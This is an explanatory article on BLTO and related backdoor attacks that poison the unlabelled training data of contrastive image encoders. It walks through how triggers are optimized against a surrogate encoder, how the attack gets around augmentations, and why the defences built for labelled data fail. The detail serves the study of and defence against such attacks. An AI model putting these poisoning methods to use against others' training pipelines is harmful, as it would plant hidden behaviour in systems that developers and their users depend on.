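# Bi-level trigger optimization against surrogate contrastive encoders

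## How can poisoned images plant a backdoor in an encoder trained without labels?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning system during training. The system works normally on ordinary inputs but produces an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the classic attack on image classifiers, the attacker pastes a small patch onto some of the training photographs and labels them all as one class. The trained classifier then assigns that class to almost any image with the patch.

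Much of modern computer vision starts without labels. A developer first trains an encoder, a network that turns images into vectors, on a large stock of unlabelled pictures, and adds a classifier later. An attacker who can slip images into that stock has no labels to falsify but can still plant a backdoor. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called BLTO, in which the attacker optimizes the trigger instead of fixing it in advance. They had observed that earlier attacks with fixed triggers often worked poorly, and they traced this to the way such encoders train.

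Attackers can get poisoned images into the training data because people gather it without checking each image. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, point to SEER, a model trained on a billion public Instagram images that they are sure nobody had inspected. Checking images by hand takes about as much work as labelling them, and avoiding that work is a large part of why people train without labels. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, review related attacks on image-text models, on graph data and on encoders that several organizations train jointly.

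### Encoders and the classifiers built on them

An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand, called the image's embedding. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to images of similar things. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The encoder only produces embeddings, so someone who wants class labels builds a downstream classifier on top of it, using a modest number of labelled images. A linear probe freezes the encoder and fits a single linear layer to the embeddings. The simpler nearest-neighbour classifier stores the embeddings of the labelled images and gives a new image the majority label among the closest ones. Saha and colleagues tested their attack with a linear classifier, while Sun and colleagues used nearest neighbours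 by default. Both classifiers label an image based on its embedding, so an attacker who controls the embedding can control the label without touching the classifier.

### One training step

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give altered copies of the same image similar embeddings. SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), makes these copies, called views, with three random augmentations: a crop enlarged back to full size, a colour distortion and a blur. One view of a truck might show the cab in a greenish light, and another the rear wheels, slightly out of focus. To give both views nearly the same embedding, the encoder has to ignore framing and colour cast and keep what they share, which is mostly the truck.

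An encoder that returned the same vector for every image would match the views of each image perfectly but be useless. Researchers call this collapse, and contrastive methods differ mainly in how they prevent it.

SimSiam, from Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, does it with very little machinery. The encoder $f$ turns two views $x_1$ and $x_2$ of an image into vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$. A small extra network $h$, the predictor, turns these into $p_1=h(z_1)$ and $p_2=h(z_2)$. Training then minimizes

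$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12 D\big(p_1,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_2)\big)+\tfrac12 D\big(p_2,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_1)\big),$$

where $D$ is the negative cosine similarity, so that the lowest possible value is −1. The stop-gradient tells the optimizer to treat its argument as a constant: in the left-hand term the update moves $p_1$ towards $z_2$ and leaves $z_2$ where it is. This looks like a detail, but when Chen and He removed it, the loss dropped almost at once to −1 and the outputs collapsed to a constant. A linear probe on ImageNet's 1,000 classes scored 67.7 per cent with the stop-gradient and 0.1 per cent, pure chance, without it. Removing the predictor had the same effect.

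The predictor also has to be on the branch that receives the gradient. In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a mirrored SimSiam in which the gradient flows through the branch without the predictor, and it collapsed. The SimSiam loss printed in Sun and colleagues' paper puts the predictor's output inside the stop-gradient. Taken literally, that formula gives the predictor no gradient and closely resembles the mirrored version. This is almost certainly a notation error. Sun and colleagues say they based their code on a public SimSiam implementation, and their SimSiam encoders reach about 91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, which a collapsed encoder could not do.

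*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduces BYOL, a method closely related to SimSiam. One network learns to predict the output of a second network, which is given a different view of the same image. The second network's weights are a moving average of the first's.

SimCLR prevents collapse more directly, by comparing each view with views of other images. A batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ views. A small projection head on top of the encoder turns each view into a vector $z$, and for two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

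$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

with $\mathrm{sim}$ the cosine similarity. Its inventors named this loss NT-Xent, but most of the literature now calls it InfoNCE, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) does. The number $\tau$ is the temperature, and it sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. Suppose two unrelated images have similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 to view $i$. At $\tau=0.5$ the closer one weighs about 1.5 times as much in the sum as the other; at $\tau=0.1$ it weighs more than seven times as much. A low temperature therefore concentrates the pushing on images that already look alike to the encoder.

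Writing out the logarithm splits the loss in two:

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}{\tau}+\log\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau).$$

The left-hand term falls when the two views of one image move closer together, and the right-hand term falls when $z_i$ moves away from the rest of the batch, which consists almost entirely of other images. Wang and Isola (2020) named these effects alignment and uniformity, respectively, in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*.

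SimSiam and BYOL have no explicit uniformity term, but they still keep the embeddings of different images apart, and researchers in this area usually class them as contrastive learning too. To explain this separation, Zhang and colleagues split each embedding into the batch average and a remainder, and describe collapse as the average dominating. In their analysis, SimSiam's predictor and stop-gradient add a component to the gradient that counteracts the average, much as SimCLR's comparisons with other images do.

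### From poisoned images to a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a trigger that causes any picture to be classified as a truck. The attacker collects pictures of trucks, called reference images, adds the trigger to each, and puts them where a scraper will find them. The victim, who trains the encoder, downloads them with the rest of the training data. Each time a poisoned image comes up in training, alignment pulls together its two views, which contain truck features and trigger features in varying mixtures. Over many repetitions, the encoder learns to give the trigger an embedding close to that of trucks. Later, somebody fits a classifier using clean, correctly labelled images and sees nothing wrong. When the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a cat, the picture's embedding lands among those of trucks, and the classifier labels it a truck.

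The poisoned images have to show real trucks because, without labels, the only way to connect the trigger to a class is to put both in the same picture. Saha and colleagues also tried adding their trigger to random images from every class. This reduced accuracy on triggered images less than the targeted attack did, even though they poisoned several times as many images. They think this is because the trigger wasn't associated with any single class.

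Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, give a short calculation that shows where the link comes from. Assume that the embedding of a poisoned image is a blend of the clean image's embedding $u$ and the trigger's embedding $v$, in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Writing $u^+$ and $v^+$ for the same embeddings in the other view, the similarity that alignment increases is

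$$(1-\alpha)^2\,u\cdot u^+ +\alpha^2\,v\cdot v^+ +\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[u\cdot v^+ + v\cdot u^+\big].$$

The bracketed term at the end represents the backdoor. It grows when truck features in one view resemble trigger features in the other, so ordinary training increases it without further help from the attacker. Real encoders only approximately blend features this way, but the formula shows that a faint trigger is at a disadvantage. With $\alpha=0.1$, the clean match has a weight of 0.81 and the bracketed term only 0.09.

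If matching views creates the link, methods that don't match views should resist the attack. Saha and colleagues tested this with two older methods, which learn by solving jigsaw puzzles and by predicting how far an image has been rotated. The same poison caused a few dozen false positives per test on average, compared with more than two thousand each for BYOL and MoCo v2, a contrastive method that compares each image with a running queue of others. Switching to the older methods would weaken the attack, but it would also produce a much weaker encoder.

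*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) found that these backdoors differ from ordinary ones in labelled datasets. With labels, the poisoned images and the clean images of the target class tended to form separate clusters that merely shared a label, and the network learned the trigger much faster than anything else. Without labels, the clusters overlapped, and the loss on poisoned images fell at about the same pace as the loss on clean ones. Several defences for labelled data rely on detecting separate clusters or suspiciously quick learning, both of which are largely absent here.

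An attacker who controls the training has a much easier job. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) starts from a trained, clean encoder and modifies it with an objective that gives triggered images embeddings like those of the reference images, while keeping the embeddings of the reference images and of clean images roughly unchanged. The attacker then distributes the encoder, either as a dishonest provider or by republishing someone else's model. This attack requires the victim to download an encoder from an untrusted source, whereas poisoning works on victims who train their own.

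Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, treat attacks that control training as an upper bound on what poisoning could achieve. They explain the gap by splitting the embedding of a triggered image into a part of length $a$ along the reference embedding and a part $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings is then $a/\sqrt{a^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}$. Maximizing it, as BadEncoder does, increases $a$ and also shrinks $v_\perp$, which holds what is left of the original image. Ordinary poisoning has no comparable way of shrinking $v_\perp$. If the poisoned images show trucks, for example, the encoder never trains on a triggered panda and so doesn't learn to ignore the panda.

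### How researchers measure the attack

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the downstream classifier assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on images without the trigger. The attacker wants clean accuracy to match that of an unpoisoned system to avoid suspicion.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training images that the attacker controls. Sun and colleagues use 1 per cent by default, but how much of the target class this represents depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, it is 500 of 50,000 images, equal to a tenth of the target class, truck. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, it is 1,300 of 130,000, or roughly all the images in the target class. Saha and colleagues instead report an "injection rate", the share of the target class that is poisoned. On ImageNet-100, their rate of 1.00 gives roughly the same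 number of poisoned images as a poisoning rate of 1 per cent.

The perturbation budget limits how visible the trigger can be. A budget of 8/255, the default in Sun and colleagues' experiments, allows each colour value of each pixel to change by at most 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use the abbreviation "BA" differently. In Sun and colleagues' tables it stands for backdoor accuracy but means clean accuracy, so a high value is good for the attacker. Chen and colleagues report "CA", "BA" and attack success rate, and their BA appears to be accuracy on triggered images, where a low value is good for the attacker. One of their CIFAR-10 rows makes this fairly clear, with a CA of 82.6 per cent, a BA of 10.9 per cent and an attack success rate of 99.1 per cent. If the classifier labels nearly every triggered image a truck, it can be right only about the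 tenth of them that are trucks. A reader who compares the two papers' BA columns directly could wrongly conclude that the attack ruined the encoder.

### Two fixed triggers and why they fade

Sun and colleagues measured their method against two earlier attacks, and the triggers in these have little in common.

Saha and colleagues' trigger is a visible patch. They take a 4 by 4 grid of random colours, enlarge it smoothly into a square (50 by 50 pixels on ImageNet-100), and paste it at a random place on each poisoned image. The attack relies on cropping, which sometimes produces one view that contains the patch and another that shows only the object. Alignment then matches the patch directly with the object.

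The CTRL attack, by Li and colleagues, uses a nearly invisible trigger that covers the whole image. It separates the image's brightness from its colour and changes only the colour, because people notice small changes in colour much less than changes in brightness. It cuts the two colour channels into blocks, converts each block into a sum of waves of different frequencies, strengthens a couple of chosen frequencies, and converts everything back. This leaves a faint ripple that repeats across the picture, so almost any crop contains some of it and both views usually carry the trigger along with the object. The attacker can also use a stronger ripple at test time than in the poisoned images, and Li and colleagues doubled it.

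Both triggers stay the same whatever the victim's training does to them, and Sun and colleagues see two problems with that. The first is that augmentations can damage the trigger. A crop may cut the patch in half or leave it out of both views, so the encoder learns nothing about it from that step. CTRL's ripple withstands cropping but not blurring, which averages neighbouring pixels and smooths away fine repeating patterns. Li and colleagues left blur out of the victim's augmentations in their own tests, although the original SimCLR recipe includes it. Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that CTRL does far better when the victim does not blur. Converting a view to greyscale, another common augmentation, should harm CTRL even more, since the ripple exists only in the colour channels.

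The other problem is uniformity. Training treats two poisoned trucks as different images and pushes their embeddings apart. The trigger is the most conspicuous thing they share, so one easy way for the encoder to separate them is to give the trigger less weight in the embedding. Uniformity therefore weakens the link between trigger and class while alignment is building it. A low temperature should make this worse, because it directs most of the pushing at images that are already close.

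The evidence for the role of uniformity is weaker than the evidence for the role of augmentations. Sun and colleagues found that poisoned images were more spread out during training under the two fixed triggers than under their own, more successful trigger. Chen and colleagues saw the success of another patch-based attack peak early in training and then often decline, and they conjecture that uniformity is responsible. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither group varied uniformity on its own. Uniformity also cannot be the whole explanation, since clean truck images are under the same pressure to spread out and still end up near each other. This is probably because an encoder that stopped recognizing trucks would do worse at matching the views of thousands of images, while ignoring a trigger found in a few hundred would barely affect its matching.

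## How is a trigger optimized against training that has not happened yet?

An attacker who wants something better than a fixed patch or ripple needs a trigger that makes the victim's finished encoder place triggered images among those of the target class. But the attacker has to release the poisoned images before the victim starts training, and the finished encoder will depend on those images. Sun and colleagues therefore simulate the victim's training. They train a surrogate encoder on poisoned data, adjust the trigger to suit that encoder, train the encoder further on the adjusted trigger, and keep alternating.

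In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Sun and colleagues use truck as the target class. They pick 500 trucks at random from the 50,000 training images to serve as reference images and leave the other 49,500 images clean, including the remaining 4,500 trucks. The surrogate is a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, which they train with SimSiam.

### The bi-level problem

*Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on poisoning image classifiers, describes data poisoning in general as a bi-level optimization problem. The attacker chooses the poison for its effect on a network's weights, and those weights are the solution to a second optimization problem, the training itself. Sun and colleagues write their version as

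$$\max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ t_1,t_2\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathcal{S}\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\ f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\Big]\quad\text{s.t.}\quad \theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_b}\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}(x;\theta).$$

The left-hand part is the outer level and is easiest to read from the inside out. The image $x$, say of a cat, comes from $\mathcal{D}$, the 49,500 clean images. The trigger generator $g$, a network with weights $\psi$, adds a faint trigger to it. The augmentation $t_1$, drawn at random from the set $\mathcal{T}$, crops and recolours the result, and the surrogate encoder $f$, with weights $\theta$, turns it into an embedding. After the comma, a reference image of a truck, $x_r$, which has no trigger, goes through its own random augmentation $t_2$ and the same encoder. $\mathcal{S}$ measures how similar the two embeddings are, and $\mathbb{E}$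 averages over images and augmentations. The attacker chooses $\psi$ to maximize this average, so that triggered images of any subject have embeddings close to those of trucks.

The part after "s.t." ("subject to") is the inner level. It requires the encoder's weights $\theta$ to minimize the contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{CL}$ on the poisoned set $\mathcal{D}_b=\mathcal{D}\cup g_\psi(x_r)$, which consists of the 49,500 clean images and the 500 reference trucks with triggers added (1 per cent of the set).

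The generator's weights $\psi$ therefore appear in both levels. Changing them directly alters the triggered cats in the outer level. It also alters the 500 poisoned trucks, which changes the encoder trained on them and therefore the embedding of every image in the outer level. The constraint prevents the attacker from scoring well with a trigger that suits some arbitrary encoder but that further training would wipe out. A trigger gets a high score only if it still works after training, when augmentations and uniformity could have weakened it.

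Both embeddings in the outer level come directly from the encoder, without SimSiam's predictor. This makes sense because the victim discards the predictor after training, and a downstream classifier also uses the encoder's output.

### One generator in two roles

During training, the generator poisons 500 images of trucks, the target class, by adding triggers to them, and the encoder learns from these images. At test time, the attacker runs the same generator on an image of any class to have it classified as a truck. The trigger on a poisoned truck only has to become associated with the truck features already in the image, but the trigger on an image of a cat has to outweigh the cat features.

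The outer level in Sun and colleagues' equation draws its images from the whole clean set. Only one in eleven of these is a truck, so the generator is optimized mostly to move images of other classes towards trucks. Some summaries of the method are less clear about this. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026), which studies whether such poison could mark datasets, describes the outer objective as maximizing similarity between the poisoning data and the reference data. But the poisoning data are triggered trucks, which any decent encoder would place near other trucks anyway.

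The poison helps at test time only if the triggers added to training images and test images have something in common. A fixed patch guarantees this, but the generator takes the image as input and could in principle add one kind of pattern to trucks and another to cats. The exact bi-level problem discourages this, because an encoder that linked trucks with a pattern not added to the cats would not improve the attacker's outer-level objective.

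### The algorithm

Solving the problem exactly would mean training an encoder to completion for every candidate generator. It would also mean working out how each small change to the generator affects the end of that training, which *Witches' Brew* calls intractable for deep networks because the calculation has to run backwards through every training step. Sun and colleagues instead alternate between short turns:

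1. Run the current generator on the 500 reference trucks and combine the results with the 49,500 clean images to form the poisoned set.
2. Train the surrogate encoder on this set for $K$ steps.
3. Hold the encoder fixed and update the generator for $J$ steps.
4. Go back to the start, for $N$ rounds in all, and at intervals replace the surrogate with a freshly initialized one.

In the first step, the attacker replaces the old triggers in the surrogate's training data, because the generator has changed since the previous round. Otherwise, the surrogate would train on poisoned data that the attacker no longer intends to release.

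The second step, the inner loop, is ordinary SimSiam training. Each batch holds 512 images, including about five poisoned trucks on average, which get the same augmentations and loss as the rest. This exposes the trigger to whatever in contrastive training tends to weaken triggers. But $K$ steps move the encoder only part of the way towards the minimum that the constraint requires.

In the third step, the outer loop, the attacker adds triggers to a batch of clean images, augments and encodes them, and compares their embeddings with those of augmented reference truck images. The attacker then uses the gradient of the similarity to update the generator's weights and bring the two sets of embeddings closer. The truck embeddings don't depend on the generator, so they are fixed targets during this step. The attacker also holds the encoder fixed, so the update doesn't account for how the trigger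 affects the encoder's training.

As printed, the algorithm gets the direction of this update wrong. It reads

$$\psi_{j+1}\leftarrow\psi_j-\eta_o\nabla_\psi\,\mathcal{S}(\cdot,\cdot),$$

where $\eta_o$ is the step size. Subtracting the gradient of a quantity makes the quantity smaller, so this rule would push triggered cats away from trucks, whereas the equation for the outer level maximizes the same similarity. The minus sign has to be read as a plus, or $\mathcal{S}$ as a negative similarity, which is how programmers usually turn a maximization into a loss. The step counters also need some charity. Both restart from zero in every round, and a literal reading would discard the generator's progress each time. The sensible interpretation is that each round continues from the weights the previous one ended with.

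Alternating between the encoder and the trigger generator requires choosing how many steps each takes before switching to the other. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) describes a different attack that also alternates, training an encoder and then updating faint noise added to every training image to ruin the encoder altogether. It used 600 rounds with 100 steps for each side when each image had its own noise pattern, but 200 rounds with 20 steps for each side when all images of a class shared one. A shared pattern receives updates from many images at once, so in a long turn it would overfit to the current encoder, when it needs to work throughout training. BLTO's generator is shared by every image in the dataset, so its risk of overfitting should be at least as great.

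Sun and colleagues also restart the surrogate, which they say helps the optimization escape local optima, solutions that no small change improves but that are not the best available. *MetaPoison* (2020), an earlier method for poisoning labelled data, gives a fuller argument for restarting. The victim's network will start from random weights that the attacker cannot know and will pass through every stage of training, so poison tuned to one network at one stage may fail on another. *MetaPoison* therefore uses 24 surrogate networks at once, each at a different stage, and resets each to random weights after a set amount of training. BLTO has only one surrogate, so its generator trains against early-stage and late-stage encoders in turn. Without restarts, the generator would spend the later rounds training only against a late-stage encoder that had been trained on the generator's earlier triggers.

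### Averaging over augmentations

The outer level augments the triggered image because the trigger has to work after the victim's augmentations. A generator optimized on unaltered images might learn a pattern that cropping or blurring removes. Averaging the score over random augmentations penalizes such a pattern.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced this idea as Expectation Over Transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They wanted to alter objects so that a trained classifier would misidentify them from any angle. At each optimization step, they drew fresh random transformations, computed the gradient through them, and used it to update the design. Over many steps, the sampled gradients approximate the gradient of the average over all the transformations. The classifier labeled their 3D-printed turtle, designed to pass for a rifle, as a rifle in 82 of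 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger alteration. BLTO caps the size of the alteration, so each augmentation the attacker adds makes it harder for the generator to produce an effective trigger.

Sun and colleagues use strong augmentations. Each crop keeps between 20 and 100 per cent of the image's area, so the smallest crop of a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image is roughly 14 by 14 pixels. They mirror half of the views, change the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of four in five, convert one in five to greyscale, and blur half. A trigger confined to the colour channels, like CTRL's ripple, would vanish in every greyscale view, so a fifth of the outer objective would reward the generator for putting part of the trigger into brightness. The blur is an extra precaution, since the victim in their default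 setting does not use it.

The reference truck gets its own augmentation for a different reason. If the generator always aimed at the embedding of one photograph in one framing, it could learn to imitate details peculiar to that photograph. Varying the truck and its framing from step to step pushes the generator to imitate what views of trucks have in common. The two augmentations are independent, so a closely cropped grey cat may have to match a full-frame truck in reddish light.

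All this depends on gradients passing from the encoder back through the augmentation to the original pixels, and from there to the generator. Augmentation software doesn't normally allow that. *Differentiable Data Augmentation with Kornia* (2020), which presents a software library for the purpose, notes that most frameworks treat augmentation as a preparatory step outside the chain of calculations they can differentiate. The mathematics is no obstacle, though. He and colleagues show that a crop, a flip or a resize computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of input pixels:

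$$O_{c,p,q}=\sum_{h,w}\alpha_{h,w}\,I_{c,h,w},\qquad \frac{\partial O_{c,p,q}}{\partial I_{c,h,w}}=\alpha_{h,w}.$$

Here $I$ is the input image, $O$ the output, $c$ the colour channel, and the other subscripts are positions. For a crop, $\alpha$ is 1 for the one input pixel that moves to the given output position and 0 for all others. The gradient at each output pixel therefore passes unchanged to the matching input pixel, and pixels outside the crop receive no gradient until another crop includes them. With resizing, an output pixel may blend several neighbouring input pixels, each of which receives a share of the gradient in proportion to its weight.

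Colour changes are just as easy to differentiate. Raising the brightness by a factor of 1.2 multiplies the gradient by 1.2. Greyscale conversion adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue, so the gradient is split among the channels in those proportions, and the generator has the largest effect when it changes green. Blurring is also a weighted sum, taken over neighbouring pixels. The random choices, such as where to crop, need no gradient because they are constants once the computer has drawn them.

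He et al. wrote differentiable versions of the augmentations to match the ones that victims use. The augmentation list in Sun et al.'s paper includes a command that converts an ordinary image into an array of numbers, as a preprocessing step would. If the list were run as written, no gradient could pass back through it to the generator, so the outer loop must use a differentiable version.

### The trigger generator and its budget

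*MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew* optimize the pixels of particular training images. A BLTO attacker also needs triggers for test images that don't exist yet, so BLTO trains a generator that can then produce a trigger for any new image in one pass.

Sun and colleagues took theirs from research on adversarial examples, images altered to fool a normally trained model. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, had built it from the same kind of layers as a ResNet. Its output is a complete image of the same size as the input, with no limit on how far it departs from the original. A final operation then enforces the limit:

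$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\min\big(x+\epsilon,\ \max(\mathcal{W}*G(x),\ x-\epsilon)\big)\Big).$$

$G(x)$ is the network's raw output, $\mathcal{W}$ is a slight blur that removes fine-grained noise, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The maximum and minimum move any value outside the permitted range to its nearest edge, and the outer clip keeps the result a valid image. Sun and colleagues impose the same kind of limit with a budget of 8/255. With that budget, if a pixel's original red value is 100, a network output of 180 becomes 108, an output of 20 becomes 92, and an output of 103 stays the same.

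Because this limit is part of the calculation, the generator learns to work within it. Training without a limit and shrinking the trigger afterwards could destroy whatever made it effective. The limit also means that a pixel where the output overshoots contributes nothing to the update, because a slightly different output would be clipped to the same value and the gradient there is zero.

Under this limit, BLTO's generator can barely change any one value, but it can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). The natural solution is a faint pattern across the whole picture, so that nearly every crop contains part of it. When Sun and colleagues subtracted an original ImageNet-100 image from its triggered version, with nautilus as the target class, they saw tentacle-like shapes spread over the frame.

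The trigger also varies from image to image, and Sun and colleagues argue that this protects it from uniformity. Marks that differ don't make the poisoned trucks look more alike, so training is less likely to make the encoder ignore them. This is plausible, but only up to a point. If the triggers had nothing in common, the encoder could learn nothing general from them, and it would not connect the triggered cat to the poisoned trucks. The generator needs to produce patterns that differ in their pixels but have similar effects on the embedding. The outer objective favours such patterns because it compares images only through the encoder.

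### The same idea with labels

The alternating scheme also works for ordinary classifiers. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2024) trains a trigger generator and a surrogate classifier together to produce a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters some images of the target class but leaves their correct labels unchanged. The researchers call this a chicken-and-egg problem because the best trigger depends on the poisoned classifier, but the attacker needs a trigger to poison the classifier in the first place.

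Huynh and colleagues' algorithm alternates faster than BLTO appears to, updating the classifier and the generator once each per batch. The classifier learns from a batch in which some target-class images carry the current trigger. The generator then learns to make the classifier assign triggered images of every class to the target. Huynh and colleagues also filter out the trigger's fine detail, because without the filter a detector trained to look for such detail caught every attack. With 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned (half of the target class) and a budget of 10/255, the attack success rate was 97.7 per cent. When the trigger was faint, alternating gave higher success rates than training the generator against a fixed classifier that had seen only clean data. This supports the premise, which BLTO shares, that simulating the victim's training produces a better trigger when the simulation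 includes the poison.

Removing the labels changes both loops. A classifier has an output for each class, so COMBAT can train its generator to raise the target class's output, and the surrogate's predictions show at any moment how often the attack succeeds on it. An encoder has no output for "truck", so BLTO defines the target by example, through the reference images. This target moves whenever the surrogate trains, because training changes the trucks' embeddings. High similarity to the target also doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. A triggered cat whose embedding has a similarity of 0.6 to trucks will still be classified as a cat if its similarity to other cats is 0.7, and the outer objective doesn't compare similarity to the target with similarity to other classes.

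In the inner loop, labels directly push the classifier to connect the trigger with the target class, though only weakly if the images are already easy to recognize. The surrogate encoder can learn the connection only by matching views of the poisoned truck images, so BLTO's simulated training has to reproduce the victim's augmentations carefully. COMBAT's description of its two loops doesn't include augmentations.

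COMBAT's objective also has a term that BLTO's lacks. Huynh and colleagues found that their generator tended to learn patterns that fooled classifiers whether or not anyone had poisoned them. The triggers had an attack success rate of 91.3 per cent on a classifier trained only on clean data, nearly as high as the 94.7 per cent on a poisoned one. COMBAT therefore adds a penalty whenever a separate, clean classifier misclassifies a triggered image. With this penalty, success on an unpoisoned classifier fell to 6.6 per cent, while success on a poisoned one rose slightly, to 97.7 per cent. BLTO's outer objective rewards similarity to trucks however the generator achieves it, and does not penalize a trigger that would work just as well on an encoder trained without the poison.

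## What is lost when the inner training run is approximated?

BLTO's generator affects the outer objective in two ways, directly through the triggered cat images and indirectly through the poisoned truck images the encoder is trained on. Solving the bi-level problem exactly requires the derivative along both routes, but BLTO computes it along only one.

### The hypergradient

Write $F(\theta,\psi)$ for the outer objective, the average similarity between triggered images and trucks, when the encoder has weights $\theta$ and the generator has weights $\psi$. Write $\theta^*(\psi)$ for the encoder weights that training reaches when generator $\psi$ has made the poison. The chain rule then gives

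$$\frac{dF}{d\psi}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial F}{\partial\psi}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\psi}}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

This full derivative is called the hypergradient. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for attacks on models that predict numbers. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) uses "metagradient" for gradients taken through training.

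The direct term holds the encoder fixed and measures how a small change to the trigger moves the embeddings of triggered images towards those of trucks. The indirect term multiplies the effect of the encoder's weights on the score by the effect of the generator on those weights. The last factor, $d\theta^*/d\psi$, takes the most computation because it has an entry for every pairing of an encoder weight with a generator weight, and each entry depends on the whole training run.

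Sun and colleagues hold the encoder fixed while they update the generator, so BLTO keeps only the direct term of the gradient. The encoder still adapts to the poison each round, but no generator update includes an estimate of how a different poison would have changed the encoder.

Suppose two changes to the trigger would move a cat's embedding equally far towards trucks under the current encoder. The first adds a pattern that the encoder will soon link with trucks if it appears on the poisoned trucks, while the second adds a pattern that the encoder will not learn. The direct term gives both changes the same score, and only the indirect term scores the first higher. Alternation can still find the better poison, but later. Once the surrogate has learned a link from the current poison, the linked pattern has more effect on the cats' embeddings, and the next generator update strengthens that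 pattern.

### A toy case

Suppose the trigger's strength $\psi$ and the encoder's responsiveness to it $\theta$ are each a single number. Suppose also that training always ends at $\theta=1+\psi/2$, so a stronger trigger in the poison produces a more responsive encoder. Let the outer objective be $\theta\psi-\psi^2$, which rewards the product of responsiveness and strength but penalizes strength itself.

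An attacker who optimizes against the clean encoder ($\theta=1$) maximizes $\psi-\psi^2$ and picks $\psi=1/2$. Training on that poison then raises $\theta$ to 1.25, and the trigger scores 0.375.

Alternating updates do better. For any fixed $\theta$ the best trigger is $\theta/2$, so the turns run $\psi=0.5$, $\theta=1.25$, $\psi=0.625$, $\theta=1.3125$ and so on, and settle at $\psi=2/3$ with a score of 0.444. The full hypergradient is

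$$\frac{dF}{d\psi}=(\theta-2\psi)+\psi\cdot\tfrac12.$$

At $\psi=2/3$ the direct term in brackets is zero, so alternation stops, but the indirect term is still 1/3, so increasing $\psi$ would still raise the score. Following both terms leads to $\psi=1$ and a score of 0.5. Alternation looks for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by moving alone, whereas the bi-level problem is a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first and takes the response into account.

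How much alternation loses depends entirely on the numbers chosen for the example. If training ended at $1+\psi/100$, all three attackers would score 0.2525 to four decimal places. If it ended at $1-\psi/2$, so that training worked against the trigger, alternation would settle at $\psi=0.4$, above the best value of 1/3. The example illustrates the mechanism but proves nothing about real encoders, which have millions of weights and no such formula for where training ends.

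### The ladder of approximations

Researchers have handled the indirect term in several ways, which require very different amounts of computation. The table lists them roughly in order, from leaving the term out to computing it exactly.

| Approach | What the update computes | What the attacker stores | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | The direct term, for an encoder trained on clean data | One trained encoder | Any effect of the poison on the encoder |
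| Alternating updates | The direct term, for an encoder that keeps training on the current poison | One encoder in training | How a change to the trigger would change that training |
| A few unrolled steps | The poison's effect on the next few training steps | The intermediate results of those steps | The poison's effect on earlier and later steps |
| Gradient matching | Whether the poison pushes the weights in the attacker's direction | One trained network | The rest of the training path, and the size of the push |
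| Implicit differentiation | The poison's effect on the final minimum | The trained weights and an estimate of a huge inverse matrix | The path that training took |
| Exact differentiation | The poison's effect on every step | Saved states from the whole run | Other random starts and data orders |

With a frozen encoder, the attacker is solving an ordinary adversarial-example problem. When Sun and colleagues removed BLTO's inner loop, the attack did worse against all three kinds of victim they tried.

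### Alternating updates: Contrastive Poisoning

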